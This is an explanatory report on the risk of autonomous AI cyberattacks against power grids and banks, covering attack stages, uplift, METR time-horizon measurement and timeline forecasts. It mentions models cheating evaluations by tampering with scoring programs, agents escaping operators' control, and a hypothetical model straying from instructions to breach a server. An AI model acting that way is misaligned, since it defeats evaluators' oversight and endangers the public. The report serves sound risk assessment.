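# Autonomous AI Attacks on Electric Grids and Financial Systems, and How the Risk Is Assessed

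## The question, its premises and the terms it uses

An autonomous AI attack is a cyberattack in which an AI system works out and performs the steps without a person guiding it. Much of the worry about such attacks concerns critical infrastructure, the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists energy and financial services among these systems, along with water, transport, communications and healthcare. The worry has grown as AI models have become better at writing and repairing software, because breaking into a computer takes many of the same skills. Researchers disagree about how close those skills would bring an attacker to causing a regional blackout or stalling a banking system.

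### The argument in premise form

The argument is short. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will soon do most computer work as well as top engineers do it.
2. Attacking an electric grid or a bank is mostly computer work.
3. Therefore such an AI could carry out the attack alone.

Testing premise 1 requires a definition of "most computer work". An AI able to do most computer work is a system that completes, at professional standard, most tasks a skilled person does at a computer. Older writing assumed a more capable system. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes a "standard" argument that starts from a machine vastly more intelligent than people, able among other things to hack into software across the world. Premise 1 requires only the abilities of a competent, tireless engineer, which makes it easier to believe and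 to measure, for instance by time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate).

The word "most" may mislead, though. If an attack takes 20 steps and an AI succeeds at each 95% of the time, independently, it completes all 20 only about 36% of the time. Retries raise that figure, possibly close to 100%, but only where a failed attempt leaves the attacker no worse off. On a defended network, a failure can trip an alarm.

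Premise 2 rests partly on a Russian hack that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* cites this hack and argues that if human hackers could already do this, an AI with highly advanced abilities could probably hack almost any system on Earth. *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, from the campaign group PauseAI, adds theft from banks and manipulation of the stock market. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argue that AI agents (models that act through software tools) can already link the stages of an attack by themselves. They add that an agent need only excel at one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker, but they call the futures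 they describe speculation.

The Ukrainian case shows that code can cut power, but on a far smaller scale than a catastrophic attack would require. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) regards an attack of that size as extremely difficult to execute and writes, "The fear is real – even if the risk may not be." A forum post, *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, objects that writers on AI catastrophe often mention a huge cyberattack without explaining how it would happen. It adds that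 such operations usually unfold over months to years, and that a scenario without the details may describe something that could not occur. Those details include how an office computer connects to a turbine.

### From the office network to the plant

Information technology (IT) covers a company's office systems, such as email, billing, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that control physical equipment. At a water company, for example, the billing office needs to know how much water each station pumped yesterday, so a server passes readings from the plant network to the office network. If a clerk opens a malicious attachment, an intruder can get into the office network and reach the billing records but, if the company has set up its networks properly, not the pumps. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues,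 2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends separating the two networks with either a firewalled buffer zone or a gateway that lets data flow in only one direction, and using different login credentials for each network. Without these measures, the intruder may be able to reach the pumps too.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on the plant network are small industrial computers that read sensors and command equipment such as pumps and breakers. They work in a loop. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, the PLC compares the reading with a target and sends a command to the pump, and the next reading shows the effect. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes industrial controllers as the devices that open valves, spin turbines and route power. An intruder who changes a controller's instructions can therefore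 operate physical equipment, and an intruder who falsifies the readings can lead operators to take the wrong action. Stouffer and colleagues warn of both kinds of attack.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a diligent defender is exposed. The technology outlet Stuff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of zero-days under controlled conditions, some up to 27 years old, in every major operating system and in popular web browsers. This ability loosens one constraint on attackers, but many intruders don't use zero-days, because a stolen password or an old unpatched flaw is often enough.

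Intrusions tend to follow the same stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who first looks for targets and their vulnerabilities, then develops and deploys the means of attack, and then keeps a foothold long enough to steal data or destroy systems. An intruder attacking a plant usually also has to cross from IT to OT and learn what the equipment does before touching it. According to the same report, most tests of AI models cover isolated skills rather than the whole sequence. In long sequences, models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. The report came out in February 2026 and draws on research with earlier models, so an assessor should test for these failings but not assume that the newest systems share them.

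### What the attack needs besides skill

An attacker starts without the login, source code, manuals and colleagues who answer questions that a software engineer has at work. Bengio and colleagues report that, in tests, success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code.

Much of what an attacker must know about a plant is also hard to find in public. Stouffer and colleagues write that OT often runs operating systems and applications unfamiliar to ordinary IT staff, and they recommend that any team defending it include a control engineer and a control system operator. The attacker needs comparable knowledge, plus facts specific to the site, such as which breaker feeds which district. Some of this information is in documents on the office network. Under premise 1, AI will be good at reading stolen documents, so the lack of public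 information would probably delay a capable AI more than stop it.

A successful command may still do little harm. An opened breaker cuts power only until someone closes it, and Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to remain able to fall back from full automation to manual operation. Some critical processes also have safety systems. Similarly, an attacker could corrupt some of a bank's records without stopping large numbers of people from paying one another.

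Van der Merwe finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in a $100 billion grid attack. The binding constraint appears to be the capacity to coordinate diverse capabilities across dozens to hundreds of targets. Both sides of the dispute can use this finding. If coordination is mostly labour, software that runs in a thousand copies supplies what attackers have lacked, and scale is one of the four advantages that Schneier on Security lists. But if coordination mostly means keeping hundreds of footholds undetected for months, more copies also give defenders more chances to detect the attack. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about which of these descriptions fits.

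Defenders can use AI too. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can fix it. Attackers may still have an advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between cyber offence and defence, notes that if the best models stay expensive to run, a defender may be unable to afford them across every system it owns, while an attacker pays to examine only a few. Plant operators have a further disadvantage because they should test a patch under field conditions before installing it.

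An attack also requires a motive. The most capable states may already be able to mount one on the $100 billion scale, van der Merwe writes, but outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them. Paul Nakasone, who formerly led the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, likewise says in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. If states have had this capability and not used it, capability alone is a poor predictor of attacks. Criminal or terrorist groups may have less to fear from retaliation and may be limited mainly by a lack of skill, which AI would make easier to acquire.

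### Three kinds of attack

The phrase "AI attack" covers three situations that call for different evidence. The most familiar is a human attacker who uses AI as help. Uplift is how much the AI raises that attacker's chance of success or lowers the cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a measure of the number of attacks, which it calls volume uplift:

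volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year, and AI raises this to twelve groups making ten attempts each. Total attempts, successful or not, rise from 40 to 120, a volume uplift of 3. The same paper separately discusses target uplift, which is how far AI lets a group that used to attack small victims take on larger and perhaps better-defended ones. It gives no simple equation for target uplift.

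A directed autonomous attack is one whose goal a person sets and whose steps an AI carries out without further help. Bengio and colleagues cite a case that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which, by the developer's account, an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and people stepped in only at critical decision points. Under the definition used here, that is very large uplift but not a directed autonomous attack, because people still helped during the intrusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) instead uses "autonomous cyber attack" to mean that a model gets from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. A model could do this and still be unable to complete an intrusion, so a high score under one definition should not be taken as a high score under the other.

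An unprompted attack is an attack on a real system that nobody told the AI to make. The formula for volume uplift can't be applied to these attacks, because there would be none without AI and the formula would divide by zero. Some attacks are only partly unprompted. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state with access to another country's food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. A person would have directed the intrusion but not the outage. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such military agents create a credible path to catastrophe, and they recommend non-digital backups to limit the damage from an agent its operators no longer control.

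Evidence about one kind of attack is a poor guide to the others. If novices with an AI model break into test networks twice as often as novices without it, the trial has measured uplift. It does not show whether the model could have done the job alone, because the novices may have supplied the judgement it lacked. If a model completes a simulated intrusion with no help, this supports the possibility of a directed autonomous attack on a target of similar difficulty. But the tester chose the goal, so the result does not show whether the model would ever attack unasked. If a model strays from its instructions and breaks into a poorly protected server, it has shown a worrying tendency and the skill to breach that server, but bringing down a grid would take far more skill. Whatever a model has done unasked, however, it could presumably also do when asked.

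Published assessments sometimes blur these distinctions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* estimates uplift using capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The AI agents in that study worked without a human partner. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and seldom recovered from errors by debugging. A human partner could have helped fix those errors, so the scores may understate uplift while fairly measuring the agents' solo ability. The distinction matters less for defence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, observes that most work on protecting infrastructure from the AI systems it hosts would pay off whether an attacker directs the AI or it acts on its own.

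### The assessor's questions

Someone who has to judge the argument faces six questions, and the later ones depend on answers to the earlier ones:

1. How close are current AI systems to the best software engineers, across the range of work those engineers do?
2. By when, if the trend continues, would AI match them?
3. What does a large attack on a grid or on the financial system require, step by step, beyond skill at a computer?
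4. What do tests (including those in cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks) and real incidents show about uplift, directed autonomous attacks and unprompted attacks?
5. How likely is a large attack in a given period, and how much would it cost?
6. What should developers and governments do about it, and at which capability threshold, or stated level of AI ability, must a developer add safeguards or hold back a model?

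## Measuring how close AI is to top software engineers

Premise 1 compares AI with top engineers, so testing it requires a scale that can measure both. The best-known is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes for new AI models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of time horizons the most famous in AI and warns that it may soon be obsolete.

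A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answer. The shortest take a person a few seconds. At the long end, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one in which a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. The measurement has four steps:

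1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that two people who need one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
2. It connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, and runs it six times on each task. Each run has a time limit and a token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, a measure of computing effort).
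3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The formula for the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The same formula can be turned around to start from a success rate:

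ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model.

The people in step 1 are good professionals but not necessarily top engineers. They average about five years of relevant experience and come to each task without knowing the project. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster, so a 40-hour METR task could take such an expert as little as four hours. This difference matters a great deal for whether AI can replace a senior engineer, but less for an attack, because an intruder is also new to the victim's systems.

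### A worked example, and the trouble with its tail

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds this to 4 hours 50. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two horizons determine the whole curve. The longer is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. At 80% success, the left side of the rearranged formula is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), which is 1.386. Dividing that by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.405 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length.

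For 99% success the left side is ln(99), or 4.595. Dividing by 0.405 gives 11.3 doublings, and halving 4 hours 49 minutes that many times leaves about 7 seconds. The curve implies the following chances at other lengths:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
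| 40 hours | 22% |

An assessor would like to know the 99% figure, since an attacker who trips an alarm may not get a second attempt. But nobody should believe the 7 seconds. It comes from extending a curve whose shape depends mostly on tasks where the model sometimes fails, and small changes in the slope move the far end enormously. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, and METR puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Taking 16 hours, the same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of nearly 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have risen a little over threefold between the two models and the 99% horizon almost ninetyfold. (METR used different sets of tasks for the two models, which makes the comparison rougher still.)

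Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be hard. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time at one task length, a tester would need about 300 independent tasks with no failures. METR's newer suite, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks for all lengths combined. Faulty tasks also matter more at this level. If one task in 50 has a broken scoring program that rejects every answer, even a perfect engineer would score only 98%.

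The formula's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time has problems even in the middle of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without that assumption, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls just inside this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in ability could change the horizon a lot.

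The average also doesn't show which tasks the model fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Trying again would help only with that last group. If an attack requires a step that the model always fails, running a thousand copies probably won't complete it.

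### Where the newest models stand

Recent models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR then reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

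Cheating makes the problem worse. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, but someone still has to decide how to count them. Counting them as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon. In METR's June 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how its cheating runs were counted. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, so none of the three is much use alone.

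Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, 2026, add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The previous suite had the same weakness, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. "About a work week" is therefore a fair but imprecise description of what the newest models can do on this kind of task.

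*How to game the METR plot*, a critique written when horizons were shorter, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then determined the result, most of them machine-learning problems or capture-the-flag challenges. It argues that AI companies train heavily on these skills, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon without much wider improvement. This is less of a reason to discount the chart for cyberattacks than for most other purposes, because capture-the-flag challenges involve breaking into practice systems, which is close to the skill needed for a real attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also tracks a separate horizon for cyber tasks.

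Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too tidy, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. A defended network differs from the tasks on most of these counts, because the defenders are other agents who respond to an attacker's mistakes. So a time horizon of one work week on METR's tasks may well overstate what the same model could do against a bank's security team.

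The horizon does not apply to all computer work either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and general computer use. It found broadly similar growth but different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Other yardsticks

SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and a set of tests checks whether it works. For a time, AI companies treated the score on a checked version, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of coding skill. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in that version, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even a flawless engineer might therefore score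 no more than about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Because these errors push scores in both directions, the benchmark can't show whether a model is slightly better or slightly worse than a person.

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's work, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of project conventions. Many attacks need only code that works once, even if it is untidy and ignores conventions, so these rejections are better evidence of AI's limits in software development than of its limits in carrying out attacks.

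Programming contests have clear scoring and give people and models the same problems, so they help show how well a model reasons within a time limit. But contest problems are short and completely specified, and each starts from an empty file. Contests also don't test reading other people's code, finding out what users need or deciding what not to build, which take up much of a top engineer's week.

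AI companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May. This share could reach 100% with engineers still directing every change, because it doesn't measure who made the decisions. If an engineer plans a change, has a model write it, and rejects four versions before accepting the fifth, the AI has still written all of that code.

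Reports of productivity have a similar weakness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, in which staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two numbers measure different things, and the first comes from informal polls and interviews. Still, a 12-fold increase in reported productivity does not imply 12 times as much progress.

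The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more demanding measure, METR's "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human produce equal improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only two made real gains, GPT-5.5 with about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 with about 1.5%. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the numbers are probably out of date. The design is still good because the models had to improve on work that strong engineers had already polished.

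### Evidence from real work

The strongest evidence for premise 1 may be the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. AI agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. No human team could approach that pace of nearly 49,000 lines a day. The job suited AI because the old program already defined what the new one should do, so the agents could check their work against it at every stage. Since the engineer remained in charge, the port shows AI greatly increasing what one engineer can do more than it shows AI working independently.

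OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much wider range of jobs. In September, the company reported that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The November update estimates that, between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

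METR's formula allows a rough comparison of these results with its chart. If we represent each range of task lengths by the geometric mean of its endpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. On METR's own tasks, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a work week. Two data points can't test the shape of a curve, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale, but the gap is far too wide to come from rounding.

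Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success and estimates time horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some agents may have failed due to ambiguous instructions or broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam's conclusion that the famous charts are wrong about the real world seems too strong, because the charts describe tasks with clear goals and automatic checks, and some real work, such as the Bun port, has both.

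Models do worse on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

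Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split between engineering and research skill in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The sample is small, but neither result was rejected because of the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Something other than writing code was limiting the developers, perhaps testing, design or a shortage of ideas that users wanted. Similarly, an attacker with plenty of code could still lack access to the target or knowledge of the plant.

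The newest comparison with paid staff is also unfavourable to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. These are research tasks, not specifically software engineering, but they fall within premise 1, which is about most computer work.

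Company benchmarks look better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Requiring five correct answers is a sensible way to test reliability, but the score doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. The model might always answer 62.5% of the questions correctly and never the rest, or it might have a 91% chance on every question, since 0.91 to the fifth power is also about 62%. These two possibilities would lead to very different performance in an attack that allows only one chance at each step.

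### What "matching top engineers" would have to mean

These results could settle premise 1 only if someone defined in advance what counts as a match. A reasonable test would give AI and leading engineers who know the code the same tasks, drawn at random from the backlogs of many organisations and including vague requests. Maintainers would judge the work without knowing who had produced it. Any human help would count as a failure for the AI, and the testers would monitor accepted work for several months to catch later faults.

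The test would need a separate result for each type of work, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers accept 95% of a model's work on 80 coding tasks and 30% on 20 design tasks, while they accept 80% of top engineers' work on both. The model's average is 82%, slightly better than the engineers', although it is much worse at design. Anyone who gave it a whole project would quickly notice the difference.

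Based on evidence up to November 2026, AI would probably match or beat top engineers in such a test on well-specified coding tasks with a clear way to check the result, at least on speed. It would probably lose on design, research judgement and long unsupervised projects. So premise 1 is already close to true for part of an engineer's work, but not yet true for most computer work at a professional standard.

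Attacks involve both easily checked tasks and tasks that need judgement. An agent can check whether a stolen password opens a server as easily as it can check the result of any METR task, and if it fails it can adjust and try again. It needs judgement to decide whether the defenders have noticed it, or whether a plant will respond to a command as expected, and it may learn the answer too late to help. An AI could therefore be worse than top engineers and still carry out much of an intrusion, while remaining weak at the parts where a mistake would end the attack.

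## Forecasting whether AI matches top engineers within five years

Premise 1 is about the near future, so an assessor needs forecast dates as well as scores. The usual method is to extend the trend in time horizons, using a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time.

### From a trend to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient starting point, because METR could still put a number on its 50% horizon: about 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose the targets are a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000. The number of doublings needed is:

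doublings = log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

This gives 3.8 doublings for the work-month and 7.4 for the work-year. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 4 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Doubling time | Work-month reached | Work-year reached |
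|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The newest models seem close to the middle row. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, really has a horizon of about 40 hours, horizons doubled 1.7 times in seven months, or about once every four months.

These dates are less precise than they look. At 4 months per doubling, the starting point's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours alone puts the work-year date anywhere from September 2027 to December 2028. The date also depends on which tasks are used. METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, while METR (2026) found 89 days for the same period with a changed suite. That difference moves the work-year date by five months without any improvement in the models.

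The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that 50% success is good enough, and that 2,000 hours of work by METR's human testers equals a top engineer's year. The last two assumptions make the target easier for AI to reach. Naam cites an estimate that a top engineer who knows the project works up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. At ten times, the target becomes 20,000 hours, which requires another 3.3 doublings. Requiring 80% success adds 2 to 3.4 more, judging by the gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. With both corrections, the 4-month trend reaches the target between spring and autumn 2030, and the 196-day trend reaches it between late 2032 and autumn 2033.

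The same exercise can be repeated on real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the implied 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to a little over 2 hours in October. It doubled about every 5 months, a pace similar to that on METR's chart but from a much lower start. At that rate, it would reach a work-year in late 2030. A work-year is about 900 times the October value, so this date is only a rough check on the table.

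### What the forecasters predict

Few forecasters directly predict when AI will match top engineers. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company faces this choice, so people could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

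In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons and more on how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies. It calls this "coding uplift", but this report uses "speedup" because "uplift" here means help to an attacker. Kokotajlo estimates that the speedup is 2 today, that it would be 20 for an automated coder, and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. In the group's full model, the doubling time shortens as automation spreads. A reader commenting on the group's blog reported that Kokotajlo's median in this model was October 2027, with a 10–90% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

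The evidence on how much AI speeds up coding today is poor. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the earlier survey gave the median of 30 heavy users and the later one a geometric mean. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure and keeping his other estimates would delay his forecast for an automated coder to spring 2030. Another reader pointed out that the speedup measures how much AI helps people, while a company can't lay off its engineers until AI works without them. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup shows roughly how far this has gone. That's reasonable if the last tasks are like the earlier ones, but they may need the most judgement.

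METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its author, Thomas Kwa, deliberately makes conservative assumptions, including that AI never fully automates AI R&D.

OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and acknowledged that the company might miss it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The table also includes Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, and the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

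| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Eli Lifland of AI Futures, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (median) |
| Brendan Halstead of AI Futures, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
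| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| METR's simpler model | Over 99% of AI research and development automated | 2032 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |

AI Futures wrote in August that it had moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

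### Different definitions or different beliefs?

A forecast date can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. The two Metaculus questions have similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, but their dates are four years apart, presumably because one milestone is much harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is harder still, since a single office job in which AI lags would delay it. Premise 1 falls between that milestone and the automated coder because it covers most computer work, which is more than coding but less than every occupation.

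Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition but forecast different dates. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project started with Kokotajlo's median settings, which gave June 2028, and swapped in Lifland's one at a time. Changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. Then changing the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from 1 year to 125 years moved it further, to December 2029. So 4 of the 18 months came from different beliefs about the pace of progress and 14 from different beliefs about what the job requires. Lifland thinks it demands more reliability and includes longer tasks.

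Going from a time horizon of 1 year to one of 125 years requires seven doublings, or 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the AI Futures model they take only 14 months, because the model assumes that doublings get faster. This assumption affects the forecast more than almost anything else. Kwa found that changing the parameter behind it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and time horizons are probably too loosely defined to settle the parameter's value.

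### Reasons to expect slower progress

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give several reasons why this growth might not last, including shortages of power and capital. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Some improvements in algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so a shortage of computing power could slow progress both directly and by limiting the gains from better algorithms. However, Kwa's model assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029, and it still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

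Good training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is actually progress in data. Better filtering of existing text seems to be a one-time gain, but companies can keep creating new practice tasks, and AI could help design them. Lifland guesses that including data in the AI Futures model would lengthen its timelines "a bit".

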